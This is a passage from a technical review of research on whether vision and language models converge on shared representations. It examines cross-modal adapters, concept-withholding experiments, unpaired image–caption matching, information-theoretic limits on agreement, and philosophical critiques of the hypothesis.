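The networks produced matching final pictures, but their internal pictures looked very different. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the image and kept separate properties apart. The conventionally trained network split single regularities across disconnected parts and mixed them with unrelated ones, which Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation". Varying individual weights changed one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time much more reliably in the evolved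 networks than in the conventionally trained ones.

Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activity, and they expect a preference for simple solutions to narrow the possibilities further. The skull networks are a useful counterexample because they could still differ considerably internally even when their outputs matched perfectly.

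It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Kumar and colleagues describe their setting as a toy domain and their paper as a position paper. Their network draws one skull, so it is only loosely comparable to a language model, and they compare evolution with gradient descent rather than two conventional training objectives. Almost every model in the convergence debate learned by some form of gradient descent. If gradient descent tends to fracture representations, it might fracture them in similar ways across models, which could make the models resemble one another.

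## Can vision representations be translated into language representations, and what fails if they cannot?

Most vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in words, combine an image encoder and a language model that were trained separately. A small trainable layer called an adapter converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model accepts in place of tokens. The adapter can be as simple as a linear map, which Merullo and others used in 2022.

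Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) built a small captioner of this kind from an image classifier and GPT-2 in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They froze both networks and trained only a linear adapter between them, using captioned photographs from COCO. The captioner named the object in 84% of test pictures of five everyday things, such as zebras and pizzas. It's puzzling that a linear adapter can do this when vision and language models almost never choose the same nearest neighbour in a gallery of 15 million items. Some of the success may come from training the adapter, as the colour-patch experiments showed for stitching.

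### What an exact translation requires

Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map translates exactly between vision and language representations, and that larger models won't change this because the obstacle is in the data. They start from standard linear algebra. Let $v_i$ be the vector for concept $i$ in one model and $w_i$ the vector for the same concept in the other.

Vision representations $v_i$ and language representations $w_i$ have the same similarity structure if $v_i^\top v_j = w_i^\top w_j$ for every pair of concepts $i$ and $j$. A linear map can then send every $v_i$ exactly to $w_i$ without changing any distance, much like a rotation. If the structures differ, no distance-preserving linear map can match all the concepts, but a linear map that stretches some directions still might.

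The condition for a linear map of any kind is that every linear relation among the source vectors also holds among the target vectors:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

Suppose the source model's vector for zebra is the sum of its vectors for horse and stripes. A linear map preserves sums, so it can map all three vectors exactly onto their counterparts in the target model only if the target's zebra vector is also the sum of its horse and stripes vectors.

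Having the same analogies in both models isn't enough. Gideoni and colleagues show this with four concepts that one model represents in one dimension and the other in two.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-dimensional model | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |

In both models, the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, so A is to B as C is to D. But D is four times A in the one-dimensional model, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), not to (4, 2), its position in the two-dimensional model. The extra coordinate represents information that only one model has, such as the lighting in a photograph.

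The same example shows that the lack of an exact map can mean little. An exact map exists from the two-dimensional vectors to the numbers, since dropping the extra coordinate turns every vector into the right number. From numbers to vectors, where no exact map exists, the map that sends $x$ to $(x, 0.57x)$ comes close, with squared errors that add up to less than 1% of the targets' total squared length.

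### Do photographs and captions have the same similarities?

Gideoni and colleagues tested the similarity condition by computing the cosine between pairs of COCO photographs and the cosine between their captions, then taking the root mean square of the difference. They divided this by 0.05, the value for two closely related text models.

| Models compared | Difference, relative to two text models |
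|---|---|
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues present the mismatch between vision and text, which is 3.3 times the text baseline, as evidence that the two modalities have very different similarity structures. But two image encoders, DINOv3 and CLIP, differ from each other more than three times as much as vision and text do, so something besides modality evidently affects the measure.

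A likely cause is that the models' cosines differ in overall level. If one model gives three pairs of photographs cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the measured difference is 0.5, even though the models agree about which pairs are more alike. Subtracting each model's average vector would remove most of this kind of offset. The baselines are also low because each compares closely related models, either two DINOv3 models or two text models from one family.

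Vision and text representations still differ when compared using CKA, a similarity measure that ignores both level and scale. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found CKA scores of only 0.48 to 0.68 between separately trained vision and text encoders on COCO. So the similarity condition fails, but the ratio of 3.3 is not a reliable measure of how badly it fails.

In about 2% of pairs, the cosine similarity between two pictures differs by more than 0.4 from the similarity between their captions. Two pictures of birds on branches have a cosine of −0.06, while their captions have a cosine of 0.97. Two city scenes have a cosine of 0.96 as pictures but only 0.44 as captions, since one caption mentions red double-decker buses and the other a spire at night. Gideoni and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to the different information in pictures and text, though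 they note that a few look like plain errors by the models.

### Analogies about capital cities

Their other test uses analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", from a dataset that Mikolov and others had built for word vectors. Gideoni and colleagues downloaded about five to ten Wikimedia images for each concept and averaged their vectors. This left 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they computed $v_B - v_A + v_C$ and checked whether D was among the ten concepts nearest to the result.

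Every text model ranked D in its top ten more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45% of the time. The average rank of the right answer was above 100 for all the vision models, compared with 373.5 for random guessing.

The test favours text, as Gideoni and colleagues partly concede when they blame the difficulty of showing abstract concepts, countries and cities in pictures. Sentences often state which city is a country's capital, but a photograph of a street in Banjul doesn't show that Banjul is the capital of the Gambia. The test also includes abstract concepts such as "unreasonable" and "smartest". The five sample images for Oman are all credited to "Chief, National Guard Bureau", so the vector for Oman may reflect one official's photographs more than the country. A test built from things that look alike in systematic ways, such as puppies and dogs or kittens and cats,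 might well favour vision.

The result also concerns maps from text to vision, whereas captioning needs a map from vision to text. An exact map from vision to text must preserve the relations that hold in vision, but text can have additional ones. Gideoni and colleagues found analogies in text that are missing in vision. If those analogies held exactly, they would rule out an exact map from text to vision but not one from vision to text.

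An exact map may also exist simply because there are only 746 concepts. If the source vectors are linearly independent, some matrix sends each one exactly to its target, whatever the targets are. A common size of vision transformer produces vectors with 768 dimensions, which is enough for the 746 concept averages to be independent. Such a matrix would act as a lookup table, and there would be no reason to expect it to work for a new concept.

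### What an approximate map can do

In practice, a linear map doesn't have to be exact. Yin and colleagues fitted a rotation to 41,391 true image-caption pairs from COCO and tested it on 40,504 new ones. On average across 21 combinations of encoders, about 146 wrong captions (0.36%) ranked above the true one. On an easier set of 1,000 photographs with five captions each, a correct caption ranked first for 36% of the photographs.

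When similarity structures differ, no rotation can translate one representation exactly into the other, but in these results a rotation still places an image close to the right caption. That is close enough to describe the image as "a zebra in a field", but not nearly close enough to pick out one particular zebra photograph.

Gideoni and colleagues answer that a more flexible, nonlinear adapter can't fix the problem either, because no adapter can recover information that the data never contained. For example, describing a plain green picture as "green" doesn't convey the shade. They accept that weaker versions of the convergence hypothesis, in which representations agree only partially, probably hold, and they mention that the vision models' scores on the analogies rose slightly with model size. Their point about lost information is right, but it applies only to reconstructing the picture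 from the word, since the picture contains all the information needed to label it "green".

### Withholding a concept from the paired data

A better test of whether two representations share structure is whether a map learned on some concepts works on others. In 2013, Mikolov and others found that a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors could translate words they had not used to fit it. Gideoni and colleagues ran an equivalent test for images and text by training vision-language models on captioned images from which they had removed a few concepts. They chose concepts that the image encoder could already classify and the language model could already describe.

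The researchers removed a training example if its text contained the concept's name or if CLIP scored the image as likely to show it. For the small models, they removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. For LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, they used 15 concepts and trained three models, each without five of those concepts. They tested the models on about 100 images per concept.

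| Model | Concepts withheld | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, choosing among 1,000 labels | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model, writing a caption | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, writing a description | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The failure is large, and a more flexible adapter hardly helped. With the small captioner, two nonlinear adapters reached 2.0% and 2.2%. LLaVA did better than the small models, which could mean scale helps. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that LLaVA might be guessing from context, since any list of things in a bathroom is likely to include a toothbrush. But it still scored 19.6% when they asked it to name only the main object.

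Leaked examples are another possible reason. An early filter missed the spelling "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs it let through were enough for LLaVA to detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved LLaVA's accuracy. So the figure without leakage may be lower than 21.5%, but very few pairs also seem to be enough for a model to connect a picture to a word it has already learned.

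Gideoni and colleagues compare this to Molyneux's problem, the question of whether a blind person who gains sight would recognise by eye a shape they had known only by touch. They cite work by Held and others in which newly sighted people could do so after a few days.

The scores understate how much correct information the wrong answers contain, because an answer counts only if it includes the concept's name. LLaVA called one zebra a "black and white striped giraffe" and one pizza a large, round pie with a crust. The mapping translated the stripes and the crust into language, but not the name. Similarly, the rotation that Li and colleagues fitted often mapped a withheld concept to a point near its name. A map learned on other concepts can evidently place a new one close to the right name, even when it misses the exact one.

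The choice of image encoder may have made the failure worse. Gideoni and colleagues wanted an encoder that had never seen captions, so they used classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. That objective rewards separating zebras from every other class, but it doesn't directly reward placing them closer to horses than to toasters. A map would need that kind of structure to extend to zebras. The experiment would be more informative with a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2.

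Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, used a similar setup, with a trained mapping between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. They withheld the names of broad categories, such as "bird", and found that the combined model could still apply them to pictures. The two results are compatible because a model that has learned to connect a picture to "parrot" can get from "parrot" to "bird" within language, whereas nothing in the training data connected any picture to "zebra".

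### Do better-aligned encoders make fewer mistakes?

Gideoni and colleagues also propose that poor alignment causes several known failures of vision-language models. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image encoder, and measured each encoder's agreement with the language model by mutual kNN. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of such failures:

- **Winoground** tests matching two images to two captions that have similar wording but different meanings.
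- **VLMBias** includes counting tasks with altered images, such as the legs on a three-legged chicken.
- **VLMBlind** contains simple geometric tasks, such as following a line on a subway map.
- **MMVP** uses pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar although other models can tell them apart.

On all four, versions with better-aligned encoders tended to score higher. But on two benchmarks of abstract and spatial reasoning, the correlation between alignment and score was close to zero. Gideoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the well-aligned encoders weren't simply better overall.

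That control is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation would also be near zero if all 37 models did badly on the reasoning tests. The models also aren't independent. Eleven use standard encoders, and the other 26 use further-trained versions, including detectors of closed eyes, watermarks and faked images. Such narrow training could plausibly damage both an encoder's general vision and its alignment with language. Four of the eleven standard encoders (two CLIP models, SigLIP and SigLIP 2) had already learned from captions, which could raise both alignment and performance without one causing the other. The MMVP result is harder to explain this way, since its images were chosen to be hard for CLIP.

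Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether improving alignment reduces the failures. An earlier version of their work, *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, claimed that the results "falsify" a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis. It also reported that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt fixed existing failures.

### Matching pictures to words without any pairs

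If vision and language representations share enough structure, it should be possible to match them without captioned images. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried this with whole categories in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. For each category, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and, separately, a language model's vectors for several phrases naming it. They then searched for the pairing of image averages with text averages that made the distances between categories most similar in the two models. With ten categories, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings.

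DINOv2 performed best, with up to 80% of the categories matched correctly on one set of ten and 100% on another, compared with 10% by chance. Schnaus and colleagues then used an algorithm to group unlabelled photographs into ten clusters and matched the clusters to names. The resulting classifier labelled up to 51.1% of the photographs correctly.

Tests on larger problems used subsets of categories that were known to align well. Accuracy was often high with fewer than about 40 categories and fell as the sets grew. The subsets were selected using the correct pairing, so these results show that favourable subsets exist but don't show that they can be found without knowing the pairing. This kind of matching also depends on the distances between categories being uneven, because if all categories were equally far apart, every pairing would fit equally well.

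*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* extends the idea from categories to individual images and captions. Its method sorts the images and the captions into 30 clusters each, matches image clusters to caption clusters by the similarity of their layouts, and uses this matching as a first guess. It then alternates between pairing each image with a caption under the current rotation and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. The images and captions came from separate halves of COCO, so no image had its own caption in the pool.

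Yin and colleagues made this more reliable by combining several encoders. All the vision encoders can process the same images, and all the text encoders the same sentences, so each group is easy to merge into one shared space. Only one search across modalities is then needed. Matching encoders one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 runs, but no runs failed when the encoders were combined first. A run counted as a failure if more than 5% of captions ranked above the true one.

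| Method | Image-caption pairs used | Captions ranked above the true one | Equivalent number out of 40,504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, one encoder pair at a time | 0 | 15.4% | about 6,200 |
| Yin and colleagues, pooled encoders | 0 | 1.0% | about 400 |
| Yin and colleagues, rotation fitted to true pairs | 41,391 | 0.36% | about 150 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.06% | about 24 |

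These results are impressive for methods that use no pairs (chance would be 50%), but they show only coarse agreement. In the retrieved examples from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, the scene and the broad type of object are usually right, but details are often missing.

Two text models are much easier to match. Jha and others introduced vec2vec in 2025 to translate between text-embedding models without paired examples, by training a translator until a second network can't distinguish its output from real vectors. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text models and found an average error of 41%, close to chance, though results varied widely between runs. The paper's own method reached 0.00% error on the same task, so the spaces share enough structure to be matched even when vec2vec fails to match them. Yin and colleagues found that vec2vec stayed near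 chance on images and text.

Representations of different languages are also easy to match. After fitting to unpaired English and Chinese sentences, the pooled method of Yin and colleagues found the exact translation 89.5% of the time, almost as often as a map fitted to known translations (92.9%). Pictures and captions are matched far less accurately, which suggests that the coarseness of their match reflects the modalities and not just the matching method.

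Success also depends on the subject matter. The pooled method did no better than chance on radiology images with captions or on molecules with text descriptions. For molecules, a rotation fitted to true pairs reduced the error to 5.6%, so a usable map existed, but the search maximises a quantity that was higher for wrong maps than for this one. COCO is a favourable case because its captions describe visible scenes, unlike most text on the web.

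### Captions that differ in one detail

A few labelled pairs may help most with fine distinctions. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) used images that each have a correct caption and a near-miss that replaces, swaps or adds a detail, such as a blue ball in place of a red one. CKA and three other similarity scores were almost the same for the correct captions as for the near-misses. This is expected, since changing the colour of a ball in every caption barely changes which captions resemble each other.

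Yoon and colleagues then trained directly for the distinction. Their method, JAM, keeps the vision and language models frozen and trains a small network on each to compress its vectors to 256 numbers. Training moves matching images and captions together and near-misses apart, while keeping enough information in the compressed vectors to rebuild the originals. The training sets contained only 200 to 1,000 pairs. The table shows how often each method preferred the correct caption to the near-miss, where guessing would score 50%. All methods except CLIP use DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2.

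| Method | Detail replaced | Detail added | Details swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAM's networks, trained without near-misses | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| Linear map, trained with near-misses | 86% | 92% | 63% |
| JAM, trained with near-misses | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| CLIP, no further training | 81% | 78% | 65% |

Most of the gain comes from including near-misses in training, so vision and language vectors apparently hold much of the fine detail that overall similarity scores miss. A linear map handled replaced and added details nearly as well as JAM, but did much worse when the near-miss swapped details between objects. This suggests that information about which details belong to which object is harder to recover with a single matrix.

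Some of JAM's advantage over CLIP may come from the captions alone. An incorrect caption made by adding a detail is usually longer than the correct one, so a model trained on such examples could score well by preferring the shorter caption. Training with shuffled pictures would show how much the captions contribute by themselves. But Yoon and colleagues report that JAM also beats CLIP on Winoground, where this shortcut can't work because each caption is correct for one of the two images.

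Larger language models did not consistently improve results. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pairs are too few to reveal a large model's advantage, and that the training objective matters more than model size for distinctions this fine.

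## Is full convergence coherent when modalities carry different information?

Training with near-miss examples can teach a model to tell a red ball from a blue one only if the captions mention colour. So it seems impossible for a vision model and a language model to reach identical similarity structures from ordinary captions. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for full convergence, but it depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for ordinary captions.

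### Why one-to-one observers would agree

Their argument is set in an idealised world where events happen one after another. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation. This mapping is one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. The argument has four steps.

1. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed stretch of time. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ for the overall probability of $a$.
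2. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations, some from co-occurring events and some picked at random, and learns to tell which are which. It gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score for the pair.
3. The best possible score is the log odds that the pair really co-occurred, which works out as

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

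4. A photograph of event $a$ turns up exactly when $a$ happens, and so does the sentence about $a$. All the probabilities are therefore the same for photographs as for sentences, and both learners reach the same table of inner products.

The logarithm in step 3 is pointwise mutual information, the measure that can order colour words from word counts alone. The constant $c$ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pairs are more similar.

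Suppose the world has four equally likely events. The table gives invented co-occurrence probabilities, with the pointwise mutual information in brackets (using natural logarithms).

| | Red apple | Green apple | Fire engine | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 0.08 (0.25) | 0.05 (−0.22) | 0.10 (0.47) | 0.02 (−1.14) |
| Green apple | 0.05 (−0.22) | 0.08 (0.25) | 0.02 (−1.14) | 0.10 (0.47) |
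| Fire engine | 0.10 (0.47) | 0.02 (−1.14) | 0.08 (0.25) | 0.05 (−0.22) |
| Lawn | 0.02 (−1.14) | 0.10 (0.47) | 0.05 (−0.22) | 0.08 (0.25) |

If the events were independent, each pair would occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Red apples and fire engines occur together 1.6 times as often, which gives a score of 0.47, while red apples and lawns score −1.14. The scores would be the same whether they were computed from a camera's images or from the text of a writer who names every event correctly.

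Now suppose the writer can't tell the apples apart and writes "apple" for both. Adding the two apple rows gives a probability of 0.12 with fire engines and 0.12 with lawns, against 0.125 by chance. Both scores are −0.04, so the writer's text no longer links apples to either one. The score for fire engines with lawns is still −0.22, the same as for the camera.

A larger model or more text of this kind wouldn't restore the missing relation. It would only give a more exact estimate of −0.04.

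### What else the argument assumes

Two observers who lose no information can still have different tables if they sample the world differently. Suppose people write about fire engines and red apples together only half as often as cameras record them together, with the overall frequency of each unchanged. The score in text then drops by log 2, from 0.47 to −0.22. People write about what they find worth mentioning, so such differences are probably common.

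Vectors must also be able to reproduce the table, and they can't reproduce the four-event table exactly. With the constant $c$ added, the vectors for red apples and fire engines would each have a squared length of $0.25 + c$, but their inner product would have to be $0.47 + c$. Two vectors of equal length can't have an inner product larger than their squared length, so a learner can only approximate this table.

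Huh and colleagues address this by requiring the world to be "smooth enough". They acknowledge that the condition they prove sufficient is strict: no two different events may co-occur more often than by chance, and the scores for different pairs must be nearly equal. With 1,000 equally likely events, where every pair co-occurs at least a tenth as often as it would by chance, the condition can hold only if those scores lie within about 0.01 of each other. Such a world has almost no relations between events to learn. However, many tables of scores that fail this condition can still be reproduced exactly, and Huh and colleagues point out that convergence doesn't need an exact fit. Two learners that approximate the same table in the same way would still agree.

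The argument covers contrastive learners, but most language models learn by predicting the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) addresses this difference by studying JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same vectors, up to a rotation, if each state of the world gives a distinct observation, the training pairs in every modality relate the same states, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation.

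They treat next-token prediction as a JEPA whose two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation. Both views share an author's wording and style as well as a subject, so representing all three helps the model predict the continuation. They give this as a reason why language models' representations only partly match those of vision models.

### How much can two representations share?

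The limit on what two models can share doesn't depend on how they learn. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $f(X)$ is a model's representation of an image and $g(Y)$ is another model's representation of its caption, then

$$I\big(f(X);\,g(Y)\big) \le I(X;\,Y).$$

Processing one input, such as a caption, can discard information about the other, such as the photograph it describes, but can't add any. A language model's knowledge from training doesn't remove this limit, because it is the same whichever photograph the caption came from.

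In the four-event world, the camera's picture identifies one of four equally likely events, which takes 2 bits. The careless writer's text conveys 2 bits when the event is a fire engine or a lawn, but only 1 bit when it is an apple, because half of all events are apples. The text therefore conveys 1.5 bits on average, and no representation of it can contain more than 1.5 of the picture's 2 bits on average.

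Huh and colleagues include this kind of limit in their more cautious version of the hypothesis. They suggest that models will converge to the same representation if their inputs are informative enough and the models are large enough. Otherwise, each model's capacity and the mutual information between the inputs will limit how closely the model with less information can match the other.

This version makes a sensible graded prediction, which fits the finding that agreement rises with caption length. But the cap is in bits, while researchers measure agreement with scores such as CKA and mutual kNN. CKA can be close to 1 even when most of each model's variance is not shared with the other. Without a way to convert bits into scores, almost any observed level of agreement is compatible with the cap, and "informative enough" has no definite meaning.

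### Keeping private information or discarding it

A model with private information can't both represent that information and fully match the similarity structure of a model without it. The two can match if the first model discards the information, but then it no longer models all of its own data.

Balestriero and LeCun put a number on this cost. They consider two models whose vectors have $k$ dimensions, all uncorrelated and with equal variance. Each observation depends on the state of the world and on a "nuisance" specific to its modality, such as a camera's viewpoint or a writer's choice of words. If $\rho$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a model's representation the state explains, then even after the best rotation, the average squared distance between matching vectors is at least

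$$2k\,(1 - \rho_{\min}),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lower of the two models' values. Suppose a vision model has 100 dimensions and uses 20 of them entirely for viewpoint. Then $\rho$ is 0.8 and the distance is at least 40, compared with 200 for unrelated models.

When all dimensions have equal variance, each counts equally toward overall similarity, so keeping private information lowers similarity substantially. Real models can put private details in directions with little variance, where they affect overall similarity much less. The dilemma remains, but the loss of similarity may be small.

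Balestriero and LeCun also show how training can lead a model to discard private information. They call separate descriptions of one scene "good views". Such views share the scene but not the wording, so representing the wording doesn't help. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, a text model with 109 million parameters trained this way scored 0.184 on mutual kNN with DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, which is 660 times larger, scored 0.154, and a next-token predictor trained on the same texts scored 0.111.

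This is good evidence that the training objective matters more to agreement than size does, at least for text. But 0.184 is still far below the score of about 0.5 that two vision models reach, and the gain comes from ignoring wording, which a model that writes text has to represent. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge a similar drawback for vision, where a system that acts through a camera must keep track of its viewpoint even though it can't be determined from a caption.

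They overstate their theorem when they say it means the Platonic hypothesis is "no longer a hypothesis". Their model relaxes the one-to-one assumption only by letting a state have many observations. Each observation must still identify its state, and the word "apple" doesn't identify a red apple. They concede that a caption describes only part of a photograph. Their theory covers this case only through a bound on how much two models can differ when their training pairs relate different states, and that bound allows disagreement.

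### Could a long enough text contain the whole photograph?

The simplest way to avoid the dilemma is to encode all of one modality's content in the other. Koepke and colleagues point out that one could write an image's pixel values as text, or turn a caption into an image of its words. Either encoding would be one-to-one and lose no information, but it would lose what makes each modality useful, such as the spatial layout of an image. A colour photograph of only 256 by 256 pixels becomes a list of 196,608 numbers, and a model trained on ordinary prose could probably extract little from it.

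Ordinary descriptions hold much less information. Even if each word were chosen independently from 4,096 equally likely words, a 1,000-word description would contain 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. The small photograph takes up about 197 kilobytes before compression. Compression would shrink it considerably, but 1,000 words still couldn't identify every possible photograph exactly.

Koepke and colleagues propose a reconstruction test that would show whether text can preserve everything that matters in an image. One system describes an image in words, a second system rebuilds the image from that description alone, and researchers compare the result with the original. If descriptions of under a thousand words lose information, the next step would be to find the part of the image that text can preserve. Koepke and colleagues mention recent work on round-trip generation and exhaustive captioning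 as starting points.

*The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) treats the same chain from image to description to new image as a practical problem, and calls natural language "inherently lossy" for visual content. It also notes that different image generators can produce different images from the same text. A poor reconstruction could therefore result from the describing system or the generator rather than from language. Researchers would need to test several describing systems and generators to see which details disappear every time.

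Success in this test could also be misleading. A generator trained on thousands of photographs of the Eiffel Tower can draw it accurately from its name, but most of the detail comes from the generator, not the text. And if researchers train the describer and generator together, the text may come to carry details in a code that no human reader would recognise. The test should therefore use unfamiliar scenes and a describer and generator trained separately.

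The result also depends on what counts as a match. Two pictures of a dog on a beach may look the same to a person even if every pixel differs. If the researchers judge the match by the distance between the pictures' DINOv2 vectors, the test misses any difference that those vectors don't capture. Asking people to pick the original from a set of similar photographs would be a stricter test.

Even a perfect reconstruction would only show that the text contains the information. A vision model and a language model could still arrange that information differently, as Koepke and colleagues believe they do. The test can therefore show only that full convergence is possible for a given kind of text.

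### Training on every modality

Two models that both learn from images, text and sound have the same sources of information. Huh and colleagues expect this kind of training to help because, if there is a shared representation, images should improve language models and text should improve vision models.

But the dilemma concerns the input as well as the training data. If a model's representation of a photograph of a lighthouse includes the tower's colour, it must differ from the model's representation of a caption that omits the colour, however many photographs the model was trained on.

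Agreement between two such models would also be weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, since they might agree only because they learned from similar data. Many multimodal models also learn from paired images and captions, which can reward agreement directly. For this reason, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) leaves most of these models out of its survey and suggests using them to calibrate measurements instead.

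### Convergence on the shared part

A more modest claim, that models converge only on the information their modalities share, is coherent. In the four-event world, adding the two apple rows in the camera's table gives exactly the careless writer's table, but the writer's table doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the camera's.

Huh and colleagues suggest that losing private information may not matter much in practice, citing CLIP's success on purely visual tasks. That is a fair point about usefulness, but people write captions about what they care about and also choose the visual tasks, so the captions and tasks probably have a lot in common.

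The information that modalities share depends on which ones are compared. Photographs and text both convey colour and shape. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey shape but not colour, so adding touch to the comparison leaves only shape. Adding a modality can never increase what all of them share. If models converge only on shared information, there may be no single representation on which they all converge.

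The claim also needs a definition of the shared part that doesn't depend on the models' agreement. Otherwise, "models converge on what they share" is true whatever anyone measures. Researchers can define the shared part this way for synthetic data, but nobody has done so for photographs and web text. Bangachev and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what the "Platonic object" at the end of convergence would be.

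### One reality or several perceptual worlds?

Koepke and colleagues think the search for a common endpoint is misguided. In von Uexküll's account of the *Umwelt*, a tick's world consists of differences in temperature, and a bat's consists of echoes. These worlds may overlap, but none is the true world that the others copy imperfectly. On this view, a cross-modal score measures how well one can translate between two differently organised representations, and a higher score need not mean they are becoming the same.

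The best evidence for this view is that models of the same modality share much of the fine structure on which vision and language models disagree, so that structure can't all be error. But the analogy is less convincing for language models because, unlike a bat, which senses echoes directly, they learn from text written by people who can see and hear. Their "perceptual world" is therefore partly derived from ours. The view also doesn't predict how much two *Umwelten* should overlap or whether the overlap should grow, so it is compatible with either a steady rise in agreement or a plateau. It describes the current evidence well, but it's harder to test than the hypothesis it would replace.

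Gideoni and colleagues take a narrower position and reject only full equivalence between modalities, arguing that no amount of scale can recover what a caption leaves out. Their conclusion is sound, but Huh and colleagues had already accepted most of it. They noted that language may fail to describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that an image can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument also doesn't establish how much disagreement will remain, because it would apply equally if captions left out a single minor detail or nearly everything.

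### Would the shared structure describe reality?

Even if models converged on some structure, that alone wouldn't show that the structure reflects reality itself. Ramidi and Scharp accept the evidence for convergence but reject that inference. They distinguish five claims: that models share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the first and reject the last.

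Their most vivid example is dragons. The English word "dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart both have vectors close to those of words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons have vectors close to those of pictures of serpents. Real dragons can't explain this match, because there are none. They add that people can mistake features of their own experience for features of the world. Someone who warms one hand, cools the other and then puts both in room-temperature water will feel the water as cold with the first hand and hot with the second.

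Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to human experience instead. Hikers encounter mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together. Recording devices are also built around human senses. Cameras capture roughly the band of light that human eyes can detect, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. Some of what photographs and text have in common therefore comes from human choices about what to record.

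This explanation accounts for dragons, since people paint and write about them in similar ways. But the dragon example is a weaker objection to Huh and colleagues than it seems, because they allow an "event" to be "any variable that indexes observations", with no further physical meaning. Somebody painting a dragon beside a serpent can count as an event. Their "reality" then includes what people imagine, which makes the two explanations similar. The definition, a statistical model of what produces the data, doesn't require a claim about ultimate reality, although the name "Platonic" suggests one.

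Human experience also can't easily explain every case of agreement. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models of molecules and materials, which learned from data such as atomic positions rather than from scenes that people had watched or described. Ramidi and Scharp raise other doubts about their own account, including the possibility that common training methods impose similar structures on unrelated data. They also describe separately trained representations as nearly identical in form, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total disagreement on nearest neighbours in large galleries.

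### Same similarities, different meanings

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no similarity score can settle what a model represents. They start from a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in a model whenever it is shown a dog or a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs, which would make its response to the horse an error, or it might represent "dogs or badly lit horses", which would make both responses correct. Both readings fit the same correlations, so finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't help to choose between them.

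The four-event table shows a related gap between structure and meaning. If we swap "red apple" with "green apple" and "fire engine" with "lawn", every number in the table stays the same, so we can't identify the red apple's row from the structure alone. Larger and less regular tables have fewer such symmetries, which is why matching pictures to words without paired examples can work. But finding the right row in another model's table only links one representation to another.

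Many philosophers answer Fodor by tying meaning to function, so that a state represents dogs if its function in the system is to respond to dogs. Older versions of this theory base function on evolution, which language models haven't undergone. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also give a state its function. They recommend studying how the later parts of a model use a representation, and which tasks succeed or fail because of it. If later layers use a pattern to produce the word "dog", and training penalised the model for producing that word in response to horses, we have good reason to say that the pattern represents dogs.

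Their argument challenges the inference from a similarity score to the conclusion that models have discovered the structure of reality. It has less force against the claim that models converge statistically, because that claim doesn't depend on what the representations mean. Landau and Keren concede that the hypothesis can be read in this modest way. They attribute the stronger reading to Huh and colleagues because those researchers link the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer and closer to the truth.

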